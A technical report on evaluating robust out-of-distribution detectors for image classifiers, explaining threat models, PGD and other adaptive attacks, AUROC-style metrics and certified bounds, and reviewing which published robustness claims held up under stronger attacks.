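# Adaptive attacks on robust out-of-distribution detectors: how to test their claims, and which claims held

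## What a robust out-of-distribution detector claims, and how the claim is measured

An image classifier trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles will assign any image to one of those classes, even an image of a handwritten digit. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags inputs that belong to none of the classes, so that the larger system can discard them, alert a person or switch to a safe mode. Inputs similar to the training data are called in-distribution (ID).

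Ordinary OOD detectors work reasonably well on unaltered images but badly on deliberately altered ones. A change too small to see is often enough to make a detector mistake an OOD image for an in-distribution one. A robust OOD detector is one whose makers claim it keeps working under such changes, within stated limits.

### Score, threshold and the two ways to cheat

Most detectors compute a detection score $h(x)$ for each input $x$ and compare it with a threshold $\tau$. They accept $x$ as in-distribution (ID) if $h(x) \geq \tau$ and reject it as out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, its largest class probability, which lies between 10% and 100% for ten classes. Other scores measure the input's distance from the training data in the network's internal representations, or come from a second network trained to tell ID from OOD inputs.

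In this report, a higher score always means "more in-distribution", but papers differ on this. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) uses a score that is higher for OOD inputs and flags anything above the threshold, so readers have to flip the sign before comparing its formulas with others.

An attacker may want the detector to accept an OOD input or to reject an ID input. Lyons Keenan and colleagues give an example of the first, in which a self-driving car should slow down when fog covers the road. An attacker tampers with the camera feed so that the detector accepts the fog as an ordinary scene, and the car keeps its speed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that few real attackers stand to earn money by crashing cars. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) adds new forms of financial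 fraud and new malware, where attackers have a more believable motive. Making the detector reject ID inputs can stall a system that hands every rejected input to a human, or push a vehicle into its safe mode on a clear road.

Attacks are also useful for testing systems that face no adversary, because they search directly for rare failures that random testing is likely to miss. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

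### The perturbation budget and projected gradient descent

Without limits an attacker could replace the fog with a photograph of a clear road, and no detector could be blamed for accepting it. Claims therefore come with a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest change allowed to any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The images within reach of an original $z$ with $d$ pixel values are

$$B(z,\epsilon) = \{u \in [0,1]^d : \max_i |u_i - z_i| \leq \epsilon\}.$$

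The condition $u \in [0,1]^d$ keeps the result a valid image. Work on small colour photographs often uses a budget of 0.01, about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, or 8/255, about 0.031.

The standard way to search this set is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it to raise a classifier's loss. Against a detector the attacker puts the detection score where the loss was. For an OOD image $z$ the update is

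$$z^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(z,\epsilon)}\big(z^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla h(z^t))\big),$$

and for an ID image the plus becomes a minus, since the aim is then to lower the score. In steps:

1. Start from a random point in $B(z,\epsilon)$.
2. Compute the gradient of the score, which tells for every pixel whether brightening or darkening it raises $h$.
3. Move every pixel by the step size $\alpha$ in that direction. The sign function throws away the size of the gradient and keeps only the direction.
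4. Project (the $\Pi$ in the formula): pull any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge.
5. Repeat, keep the highest-scoring image found, and start again from other random points.

A pixel starts at 0.500, with $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $\alpha = 0.01$. If brightening always helps the attack, the pixel moves to 0.510, 0.520 and 0.530. The next step would take it to 0.540, but the projection returns it to 0.531. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, set $\alpha = 2.5\,\epsilon/N$ for $N$ steps. The steps add up to $2.5\,\epsilon$, a little more than the $2\,\epsilon$ width of the allowed range, so a pixel can reach either edge from any starting point.

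A PGD result on a detector depends heavily on the choice of starting points, because the score can be completely flat around OOD images. Where it is flat, the gradient is zero and PGD cannot move, which is one form of gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better, but their evidence came from classifiers attacked around ID images.

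Running PGD with default settings is also not enough. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence and targets whatever the defence relies on, and Carlini and colleagues regard it as the most important part of any defence paper. *TriScore* (2026) shows how much the choice of attack can change the result. The paper describes a detector that runs on top of an existing classifier, and counts the altered images that the classifier mislabels and the detector fails to flag. With the Swin-T network, an attack on the classifier alone succeeded in this way for 16.3% of images, compared with 99.3% for an attack on the classifier and detector together. The paper says that its detector is not robust to the second attack.

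### Empirical claims and certificates

If a detector survives an attack, the result is empirical. It shows only that these attacks, with these settings, did not find an image that breaks the detector, and a better attack may find one. A certificate is a proof that no image within the budget moves the score past a stated value, so it holds against any attack within that budget.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, illustrate the difference between withstanding an attack and having a proof of robustness. They altered a photograph of a chimpanzee within a budget of 0.01 and tested it on classifiers with ten classes, none of them apes. A classifier trained to give low confidence on unaltered outliers became overconfident. Confidence stayed low for ACET, which was trained on attacked outliers, and for GOOD, the paper's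 own method. The attack failed against both, but only GOOD also has a proof that its confidence stays below 22.7% for every image within the budget, where 10% would be complete uncertainty. Such a proof is useful for measuring a claim because it gives an upper bound on the score.

### From scores to AUROC and FPR95

The usual summary number is the AUROC, or AUC for short: the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. With $x$ drawn from the ID data and $z$ from the OOD data,

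$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Pr\big[h(x) > h(z)\big].$$

On finite test sets, the AUC is the share of all pairs of one ID and one OOD input in which the ID input scores higher. A perfect detector gets 100% and random guessing gets about 50%. Below 50%, OOD inputs tend to score higher than ID ones. Standard software counts a tie as half a pair, so a detector that returns the same number for every input gets 50%. Bitterwolf and colleagues define a conservative AUC that gives no credit for ties, which matters only when many scores are equal, for instance because of rounding.

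AUROC needs no threshold, but a deployed detector does. FPR95 fixes one: choose $\tau$ so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, then report the share of OOD inputs it accepts at that $\tau$,

$$\mathrm{FPR95} = \Pr\big[h(z) \geq \tau_{95}\big], \qquad \text{where } \Pr\big[h(x) \geq \tau_{95}\big] = 0.95.$$

A lower false positive rate is better, but papers differ in what they call a false positive. Some use the term for ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags, as in *TriScore*'s 5% false positive rate.

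### Worst-case, adversarial and guaranteed AUC

Under attack the quantity of interest is the worst-case AUC, in which every OOD input gives way to the highest-scoring image within its budget:

$$\mathrm{WCAUC} = \Pr\Big[h(x) > \max_{u \in B(z,\epsilon)} h(u)\Big].$$

The maximum is taken separately for each OOD input. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) considered using the single worst input in the whole OOD set, but decided against it because one badly handled image would bring the figure close to zero.

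Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a realistic network, so it has to be boxed in from both sides. An attack finds some image $z_{\mathrm{adv}}$ in the budget, and its score cannot exceed the maximum. A certificate gives a number $\bar h(z)$ that the maximum cannot exceed. Putting each in place of the maximum gives the adversarial AUC (AAUC) and the guaranteed AUC (GAUC):

$$\mathrm{AAUC} = \Pr\big[h(x) > h(z_{\mathrm{adv}})\big], \qquad \mathrm{GAUC} = \Pr\big[h(x) > \bar h(z)\big].$$

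The order of the three follows pair by pair. Suppose an ID input scores above the proved bound $\bar h(z)$. Then it also scores above the true maximum, which is no larger, and above the attacked score, which is no larger still. Every pair that counts towards the GAUC thus counts towards the worst-case AUC, and every pair that counts there counts towards the AAUC:

$$\mathrm{GAUC} \leq \mathrm{WCAUC} \leq \mathrm{AAUC}.$$

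On a single set of test inputs, a stronger attack can only lower the AAUC and a tighter proof can only raise the GAUC. Bitterwolf and colleagues attacked 1,000 images per test set but computed their bounds on the full sets, so a gap of about one point between their AAUC and GAUC can be sampling noise.

The AAUC should be computed from the highest score that any attack reached on each input, because no single attack is always the strongest. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested a detector of manufacturing defects, a closely related task, with an adaptive attack through every component at 8/255. On most measurements, this attack lowered performance by 5 to 10 points more than plain 20-step PGD did. It was slightly weaker than plain PGD on VisA, one of the three datasets.

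In this example, four ID inputs have scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.55. The list below gives three values for each of four OOD inputs, A to D: the score before an attack, the score after it, and a proved upper bound on the score. The number next to each value is how many ID inputs score higher.

| OOD input | Clean score | ID above | Attacked score | ID above | Proved bound | ID above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
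| A | 0.5 | 4 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 4 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.82 | 1 |
| C | 0.3 | 4 | 0.58 | 3 | 0.65 | 2 |
| D | 0.2 | 4 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Total of 16 pairs | | 16 | | 10 | | 7 |

The clean AUROC is 16/16 = 1, the AAUC is 10/16 = 0.625 and the GAUC is 7/16 ≈ 0.44. The worst-case AUC lies between the last two. A better attack might lower the AAUC to 7/16, but no attack can lower it further.

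The same numbers give an exact worst-case FPR95 of 75%, even though the worst-case AUC remains uncertain. To accept at least 95% of four ID inputs, the detector must accept all four, which puts the threshold at 0.55. At that threshold, it rejects every clean OOD input but accepts three of the four attacked ones. No attack can get the fourth, D, accepted, because its proved bound of 0.5 is below the threshold.

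If nothing has been proved about a detector's scores, its GAUC is 0 by definition, because the only safe upper bound on the score is infinity and no ID input can exceed it. Meinke and colleagues report a classifier, adversarially trained on ID images, with a GAUC of 0 and an AAUC of 75.3% on the same test. The evidence that a detector is broken is therefore a low AAUC, since a GAUC of 0 may only reflect the lack of a proof.

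### What a claim must state before anyone can test it

Carlini and colleagues ask that a defence come with a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, because without one no experiment can contradict the claim. An attack that succeeds with a larger budget than the one in a paper's robustness claim may be well worth knowing about, but it does not refute the paper. For an OOD detector, the threat model has to specify six things.

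- Which side the attacker alters: OOD inputs, ID inputs or both. Meinke and colleagues leave ID inputs alone on purpose, partly because robustness there costs classification accuracy and partly because an ID image with a strange perturbation is arguably no longer in-distribution. Azizmalayeri and colleagues reply, in effect, that a change which leaves the meaning of an image intact should leave the verdict intact too.
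- The norm, meaning the way of measuring the size of a change. The budget above caps each pixel (the $\ell_\infty$ norm). The $\ell_2$ norm caps the overall Euclidean length of the change, so a few pixels may change a lot. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, certify detection in $\ell_2$. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, and moving each by 0.01 gives an $\ell_2$ distance of about 0.55. An $\ell_2$ certificate with radius 0.25 does not cover that image.
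- The budget. Meinke and colleagues retrained ATOM, a detector that learns from attacked outliers, with CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) as the ID data and the house numbers of SVHN as OOD. Its AAUC was 67.0% at a budget of 0.01 and 15.2% at 8/255.
- The score, and the threshold if there is one. Azizmalayeri and colleagues read two scores off the same adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network while attacking OOD inputs at 8/255. With confidence as the score the AUROC was 33.5%; with a distance to the training classes it was 60.3%.
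- What the attacker knows. The usual assumption is white-box access, which means complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random noise for each input qualifies. A fixed hidden vector does not.
- The OOD test sets. Meinke and colleagues' retrained ATOM model for CIFAR-10, the ten-class sister of CIFAR-100, had an AAUC of 98.4% against resized images from the scene collection LSUN and 12.1% against crops from the same collection.

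Recent papers cover more of this list than older ones did. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026), for example, names two white-box attacks, runs them over a range of budgets, and separates near-OOD sets, which look like the ID data, from far-OOD sets.

### One detector, two verdicts

ATOM shows what happens when an item is missing. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked it with 100-step PGD at 8/255. They used CIFAR-100 as the ID data and averaged the results over eight OOD sets.

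| Inputs attacked | AUROC of ATOM |
|---|---|
| None | 92.5% |
| OOD only | 72.8% |
| ID only | 8.9% |
| Both | 8.5% |

The second row gives some support to the claim that ATOM resists attacks on OOD inputs. The third row shows that "ATOM is a robust OOD detector" is false, if it covers both kinds of mistake, as most readers would assume. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trace the weakness to training, which exposes ATOM and ACET only to attacks on outliers. Even the 72.8% is an AAUC, so it measures how well ATOM held up against one attack and is not a lower bound on its performance. Meinke and colleagues ran a wider set of attacks on the original authors' CIFAR-100 model, using partly different OOD sets and about a third of the budget, and reached an AAUC of 0.2% on two of those sets.

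The choice of metric can change the verdict just as much, even for a detector with a certificate. ProoD, the detector that Meinke and colleagues propose, separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN with a clean AUC of 98.3%. At an attack budget of 0.01, its GAUC is 53.3% and its AAUC is 54.1%, so its worst-case AUC is provably better than chance and known to within a point. But its FPR95 rises from 9.1% to 100%. The AUC measures only how often an SVHN image scores below a CIFAR-10 image, and the attacked images still do so slightly more than half the time. However, they all pass the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, so a system using that threshold would detect none of them.

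## Aiming the attack at the detector's own score

An attack on a classifier searches for a change to the image that alters the predicted label. A detector can withstand this attack without being robust, because changing the label doesn't necessarily change the detection score. On an ID image, the attack can even make the detector look better than it is. PGD on the classification loss often produces a wrong class with very high confidence, and a detector that uses confidence as its score then accepts the image as in-distribution, which counts as a correct answer. On an OOD image, changing the label makes little sense as a goal, because no label was right to begin with.

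OSAD (Open-Set Adversarial Defense) is a classifier with denoising layers, trained on attacked ID images and also trained to reconstruct the clean image from the attacked one. Its developers tested its detection only against attacks on the classification. In 2022, Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested OSAD and their own detector, ATD, against both attacks on the classification and attacks on the detection score, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

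| | OSAD, classifier attacked | OSAD, detector attacked | ATD, classifier attacked | ATD, detector attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 41.9% | 77.7% | 62.2% | 84.7% |
| Detection AUROC | 81.3% | 54.4% | 91.8% | 83.7% |

Each attack mainly damaged what it was optimising against. OSAD looks like a decent detector in one column but is barely better than chance in the next, at 54.4%. That figure matches the one the same paper gives for attacks on ID images alone. When the attacker alters the OOD images too, OSAD drops to 25.1%.

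### Objectives for five kinds of detector

A gradient-based attack can't use the accept-or-reject decision as its objective, because the decision is a step function of the score and its gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold. The attacker instead optimizes the score itself, raising it for an OOD input and lowering it for an ID input. In the table, $s_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$ (the network's raw output before the softmax turns it into a probability $p_k(x)$), and $f(x)$ is the vector of internal features just before the last layer.

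| Detector | Score $h(x)$ | How to get an OOD input accepted | Where gradients get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | $\max_k p_k(x)$ | Push one class's logit above the rest | Saturated softmax; maximum over classes |
| Energy | $T\log\sum_k e^{s_k(x)/T}$ | Raise the logits of any class | Not at the output |
| Mahalanobis distance | $-\min_k\,(f(x)-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_k)$ | Move the features towards one class mean $\mu_k$ | Minimum over classes; fitted layer weights |
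| Extra "OOD" class | $1-p_{K+1}(x)$ | Push an ordinary logit above the OOD logit | Hard choice of the winning class |
| Separate discriminator | $D(f(x))$ | Raise the discriminator's output before its sigmoid | Saturated sigmoid; frozen encoder |

With maximum softmax probability, the maximum over classes is harmless when the input is OOD, because two maximisations can trade places:

$$\max_{u\in B(z,\epsilon)}\ \max_k\, p_k(u)\;=\;\max_k\ \max_{u\in B(z,\epsilon)} p_k(u).$$

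For an OOD image, the attacker can run one attack per class and keep the best result, whereas a single run tends to follow whichever class led at the start. For an ID image, the attacker has to minimise the largest class probability. Attacking each class separately no longer works, because lowering the leading class's probability raises another's. The sensible aim is to bring all $K$ probabilities close to $1/K$.

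The softmax itself causes more trouble. The derivative of $p_k$ with respect to its own logit is $p_k(1-p_k)$, which shrinks towards zero as the probability nears 1. If one class out of ten leads each of the others by 20 logits, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds its probability to exactly 1 and this derivative to exactly 0. All that remains is a contribution of about $2\times10^{-9}$ from each rival class. An attacker who wants to lower the score of a confidently classified ID image may start in just such a spot. Working with logits avoids the problem. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, used for some of their attacks a loss that Carlini and Wagner had introduced,

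$$\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} s_i(x)-s_t(x),\,-\kappa\Big).$$

It keeps falling as the chosen class $t$ pulls ahead and levels off only at a lead of $\kappa$ logits.

The energy score has no such flat region at the output. *TriScore* writes energy with the opposite sign, so that higher means more OOD; the table has the flipped version. Its gradient is a weighted average of the logit gradients,

$$\nabla h(x)=\sum_k \frac{e^{s_k(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x)/T}}\,\nabla s_k(x),$$

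and since the weights add up to one, it does not fade as confidence grows. An attack on confidence is no substitute for an attack on energy. With two classes and $T=1$, logits of 5 and 5 give 50% confidence and an energy score of 5.69, while logits of 2 and −2 give 98.2% confidence and an energy score of 2.02. A change from the first pair to the second would help against a confidence detector and hurt against an energy detector.

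A Mahalanobis detector measures the distance from an input's features to the mean of each training class, rescaled by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the training features, and keeps the smallest distance. Only the nearest class contributes to the gradient, so PGD moves toward the class that was nearest at the start, even if another is easier to reach. For OOD inputs, running the attack separately for each class solves this. For ID inputs, the attacker must move away from all the means at once. Replacing $\min_k d_k$ with the soft minimum $-\gamma\log\sum_k e^{-d_k/\gamma}$ helps because every class then contributes to the gradient. A relative version of the detector subtracts the distance to the mean of the whole training set, so moving an OOD input away from that mean also lowers its score. An attack on the plain distance would miss this.

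Some Mahalanobis detectors add up distances from several layers, using weights fitted beforehand with a regression. If the regression sits outside the network's code, automatic differentiation stops there, and the attacker has to copy the weights in as constants. Guessing equal weights is risky because a regression can give a layer a negative weight, and then moving closer to the class mean at that layer lowers the score.

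An attacker can add the distance to its objective and lose very little of its original success. In a test in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), Mahalanobis detection caught every altered CIFAR-10 image when the attacker ignored the detector. Adding a small multiple of the distance to the attacker's loss cut detection to 0%, and at least 99% of the attacks still achieved their original aim. A second detector, fitted on separate data, also missed them all, so the attacker needed to know what kind of detector was running but not its parameters. The test used large perturbations, with an $\ell_2$ length of about 12, so it does not show how small a budget would have been enough.

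A classifier with an extra class for OOD inputs rejects an image when that class scores highest. Picking the highest-scoring class gives no gradient, but the margin $\max_{k\le K}s_k(x)-s_{K+1}(x)$ does, and the classifier accepts the image once the margin is positive. Sehwag and colleagues trained such a classifier on attacked outliers. With only 5,000 ImageNet photographs in training, the success rate of attacks that started from ImageNet fell from 44.9% to 7.4%. However, they counted an attack as a success only if the classifier assigned the image to a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 class. An image assigned to any other CIFAR-10 class would also have evaded the detector. The 7.4% is therefore a lower bound on the share of images that can evade it, and a test of detection alone should use the margin above.

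A discriminator is a second network that estimates the probability $D$ that an input is ID. Its sigmoid saturates like a softmax, so the attacker raises $\log\big(D/(1-D)\big)$ instead of $D$. If the discriminator sits on top of a pre-trained encoder, as in ATD, the attack must backpropagate through the encoder to the pixels, and code that treats the encoder as frozen may have disabled those gradients. Azizmalayeri and colleagues note that the published guidelines for OpenGAN, another discriminator, call for running it in training mode, which makes an image's score depend on the other images in its batch. An attacked image that passes in one batch may therefore fail in another.

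They attacked OOD inputs through several of these scores at 8/255, again with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

| Detector | Clean AUROC | AUROC with OOD inputs attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, maximum softmax probability | 97.5% | 17.2% |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 99.5% | 49.5% |
| OpenGAN on features | 97.1% | 42.5% |
| OpenGAN on pixels | 81.8% | 0.8% |

These attacks used ten steps and one random start. The higher figure for Mahalanobis distance may be due more to the short attack and the hard minimum than to any strength of the distance.

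Attacking a detector's final score is a good default, but it is not always the strongest attack. The detector ROSS, from *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, scores noisy copies of an input and combines the results. Attacking this whole procedure was less effective than running plain PGD on the underlying score, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher. The paper's explanation is that gradients averaged over random noise are less precise.

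### Matching the features of a real image

An attacker can beat a score that depends only on internal features without differentiating the score at all. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder*, take an OOD image $z$ and a real ID image $x$ and look for

$$\min_{u\in B(z,\epsilon)}\ \|f(u)-f(x)\|_2^2.$$

The search works like PGD on the score, except that each step changes the pixels so as to reduce this distance.

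If the features match exactly, so does every score computed from them, even if the computation involves a hard minimum, fitted weights or a table lookup. A near match is often enough. For example, suppose a detector's score is the distance to the $k$-th nearest stored training vector. If $f(u)$ lies within $r$ of $f(x)$, their distances to each stored vector differ by at most $r$, so their scores do too. Against a detector that uses features from several layers, the attacker has to match the features in all of them. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* reports that an attack with an objective covering two layers evaded every Mahalanobis-type variant tested, whether the classes shared a covariance matrix or had one each.

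Liang and colleagues argue that matching images exist because the network reduces the dimension of its input. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, turns a colour image with 150,528 values into 512 features. If the network were one linear layer, $f(x)=Wx$, $W\eta=0$ would have at least 150,528 − 512 = 150,016 independent solutions. Adding any of them to an image would change the pixels but leave the features unchanged.

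A real network is not linear, so for that case they use a counting argument. There are $256^{150{,}528}=2^{1{,}204{,}224}$ possible images with 8-bit colours, but only about $2^{32\times512}=2^{16{,}384}$ vectors of 512 numbers at 32 bits each. On average, about $2^{1{,}187{,}840}$ images must therefore map to each vector.

The counting argument proves that different images share features, but not that a given chest X-ray has a match within a small perturbation budget. It also leaves open the possibility that the only images sharing features with a photograph of a dog are other photographs of dogs. Liang and colleagues address this second gap by assuming that OOD images are mapped uniformly at random to feature vectors, but there is no reason to expect that of a trained network. Their case therefore rests on their experiments.

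They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs as ID images and started the attacks from a chest X-ray, a lung scan and a random-noise image, limiting the $\ell_2$ size of the change to each. For most of the attacked images, the features differed from their targets by an average of less than 0.1% of the largest feature value. They then tried to distinguish the attacked images from the photographs using maximum softmax probability.

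| Starting image | AUROC, ResNet-18 | AUROC, DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 64.3% | 63.8% |
| Lung scan | 63.3% | 65.1% |
| Random noise | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Even a perfect feature match lowers AUROC only to 50%, because the attacked images then get the same scores as ordinary ID images. Directly maximizing the score can lower AUROC much further, as it did for OpenGAN (0.8%). An attacker using feature matching can close part of this gap by choosing ID images with unusually high scores as targets.

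A detector can be fooled even if its representation keeps all of the image's dimensions. Glow, a generative model that assigns a likelihood to each image, has an internal representation with as many dimensions as the image. Liang and colleagues used the same algorithm to target Glow's likelihood instead of the features, and could alter an OOD image so that its likelihood matched that of real face photographs.

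Feature matching does not fool detectors based on reconstruction error. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it, and the detector rejects images that are rebuilt poorly. If an attacked X-ray has the code of a dog photograph, the autoencoder rebuilds the dog, which differs so much from the X-ray that the attack makes detection easier. Liang and colleagues left a combined detector for future work. Such a detector would still need to be tested against an attacker who directly lowers the reconstruction error, because feature matching is the wrong objective for attacking it.

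### When the attacker also wants a chosen class

An attacker who puts a logo beside a road may want a car to classify it as a particular traffic sign, rather than merely accept it as some sign. Sehwag and colleagues printed custom signs and got a traffic-sign classifier to assign the class they wanted in 95.2% of cases, though they set no limit on how much they altered the image inside a mask. They also attacked a commercial content-moderation service, with access only to its output. They got it to label each of 30 harmless images of digits, clothes and noise as explicit, as gore and as every other objectionable category, using 3,000 queries on average.

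Their tests of OOD detectors used the same kind of attack, running 100 steps of PGD on each OOD image to make the classifier predict a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 class. The two detectors were ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the input before computing the confidence, and a classifier trained to assign equal probability to every class on synthetic outliers. The table gives the share of attacked OOD images that each detector accepted, at thresholds that accept 95% of ID images.

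| OOD images | ODIN, 8/255 | ODIN, 16/255 | Calibrated classifier, 8/255 | Calibrated classifier, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 (everyday scenes) | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Random noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

An attack on the classifier's predicted class worked against ODIN because ODIN's score is based on the classifier's confidence. An image that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen class with near certainty also passes the detector, without extra effort from the attacker.

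The low success rates are weak evidence of robustness. ODIN's 0% on random noise was for a DenseNet, and attacks from noise succeeded almost every time on another network. For the calibrated classifier, the success rate stayed well below 100% even when Sehwag and colleagues removed the limit on how much the attack could change the image. Without that limit, an attacker could replace the image with a CIFAR-10 photograph, which the detector accepts 95% of the time, so the attack must have missed images that would have succeeded. Sehwag and colleagues suspected that uninformative gradients were the cause.

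Except for MNIST digits, OOD images were also better starting points than ID images for reaching a random target class. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier adversarially trained on ID images, attacks at 8/255 reached the target from 22.9% of CIFAR-10 images, 44.9% of ImageNet images, 87.9% of noise images and 5.1% of MNIST digits. When the target was the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, attacks succeeded on at most 12.2% of images from any source. Results for targeted attacks therefore depend heavily on how the tester picks the target.

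When a detector's score does not depend on the classifier's confidence, a change that moves the image toward the attacker's chosen class $t$ can worsen its detector score. Attacks usually handle this by minimising a weighted sum $L_t(u)-\lambda h(u)$, where $L_t$ is the classification loss for $t$ and $h$ is the detector's score. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, point out that the right $\lambda$ is unknown and may change during a single attack. A bad choice causes what they call perturbation waste, where the attack uses its budget to push the score far past the threshold while the image is still not classified as $t$, or the reverse.

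They propose two replacements. Write $a=-\nabla L_t$ for the direction that favours the chosen class and $b=\nabla h$ for the direction that raises the detection score. Selective descent steps along $a$ while the image is outside the chosen class and along $b$ once it is inside. Orthogonal descent follows the same schedule, but first removes from each direction the part that would disturb the other goal:

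$$a_\perp=a-\frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}\,b,\qquad b_\perp=b-\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|^2}\,a.$$

The paper's printed equation swaps the two gradients inside the projection. In the correct version, let $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(-0.6,\,0.8)$. A step along $a$ lowers the detection score, because $a\cdot b=-0.6$. Projecting out $b$ gives $a_\perp=(0.64,\,0.48)$, which still makes progress towards the class and, for a small step, leaves the score unchanged. This becomes only approximate if signs are taken afterwards, as PGD with a per-pixel budget normally does, because $(0.64,\,0.48)$ becomes $(1,1)$ and is no longer orthogonal to $b$.

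Bryniarski and colleagues tested both methods on four detectors of adversarial examples, which are meant to flag altered ID images. An attack succeeded if the classifier assigned the image to a randomly chosen wrong class and the detector, set to flag 5% of clean images, did not flag it. The budget was 0.01.

| Detector | Success in the original evaluation | Selective | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
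| Honeypot (planted weaknesses that attract attacks) | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis (hidden activations) | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency (two classifiers compared) | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Steganalysis (statistics of neighbouring pixels) | 3% | not run | 98.8% |

With perturbations of up to 8/255, every attack tested succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. The same method also applies to an OOD image that must both pass a detector and be classified as a chosen class, because the two conditions have the same form. These numbers do not measure that case, though.

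Orthogonal descent is not always the strongest option. It did much worse than selective descent on Dense Layer Analysis, and Bryniarski and colleagues themselves warn against applying it blindly. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detector that checks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. At 8/255 and a 5% false alarm rate, orthogonal descent left 33.7% of images either correctly classified or flagged, while the old weighted sum, run through the complete detector, left between 20.7% and 23.4%, depending on $\lambda$. Yun and colleagues also measured how much the attack's goals conflict, using the cosine between the gradient for misclassification and the gradient for suppressing one of the detector's two component scores. The cosine had a median of −0.762 and was negative for 99.8% of images. At that median, removing the conflicting part leaves about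 65% of a gradient's length.

### Attacks on the classifier as a benchmark

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 post-hoc detectors, which run on top of an existing classifier without retraining it. The study deliberately targeted the classifiers rather than the detectors, using PGD and three other attacks to alter ID test images until the classifier mislabelled them. It then measured how well each detector told the altered images from the originals. No attack used a detector's score or started from an OOD image. The results therefore show whether an OOD detector catches ordinary attacks on a classifier, but not how hard it is to get an OOD input accepted.

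Most of the detectors did badly. With PGD at 4/255 on an ImageNet classifier, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.12%, so the altered images almost always looked more in-distribution than the originals. Mahalanobis distance reached 99.95% on the same images but was close to chance against a single-step attack.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) ran the complementary test in *Learning to Verify* as a baseline for their own detector. They also altered CIFAR-10 images within 8/255 on a ResNet-18, but included each detector's own score in the attack. The comparison is inexact because each team trained its own networks, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far used a simpler, diagonal covariance for the Mahalanobis distance.

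| Score | AUROC, PGD on the classifier (Lorenz and colleagues) | AUROC, attack including the score (Vashagh and Razavi-Far) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 43.6% | 2.7% |
| Energy | 39.6% | 1.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.5% | 0.6% |

Mahalanobis distance went from clearly the best of the three to the worst. The gap is so large that the differences in set-up probably don't explain all of it.

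Lorenz and colleagues propose a roadmap with four successive levels: strong standard attacks, larger datasets and varied networks, a strategy for countering attacks, and adaptive attacks or altered OOD inputs. They want every new detector to go through at least the first level. They included the fourth for completeness and do not believe withstanding adaptive attacks is the ultimate goal for OOD detectors. Many detectors are meant to catch natural changes in the data, and Lorenz and colleagues observe that current ones rarely do well on both natural and adversarial inputs.

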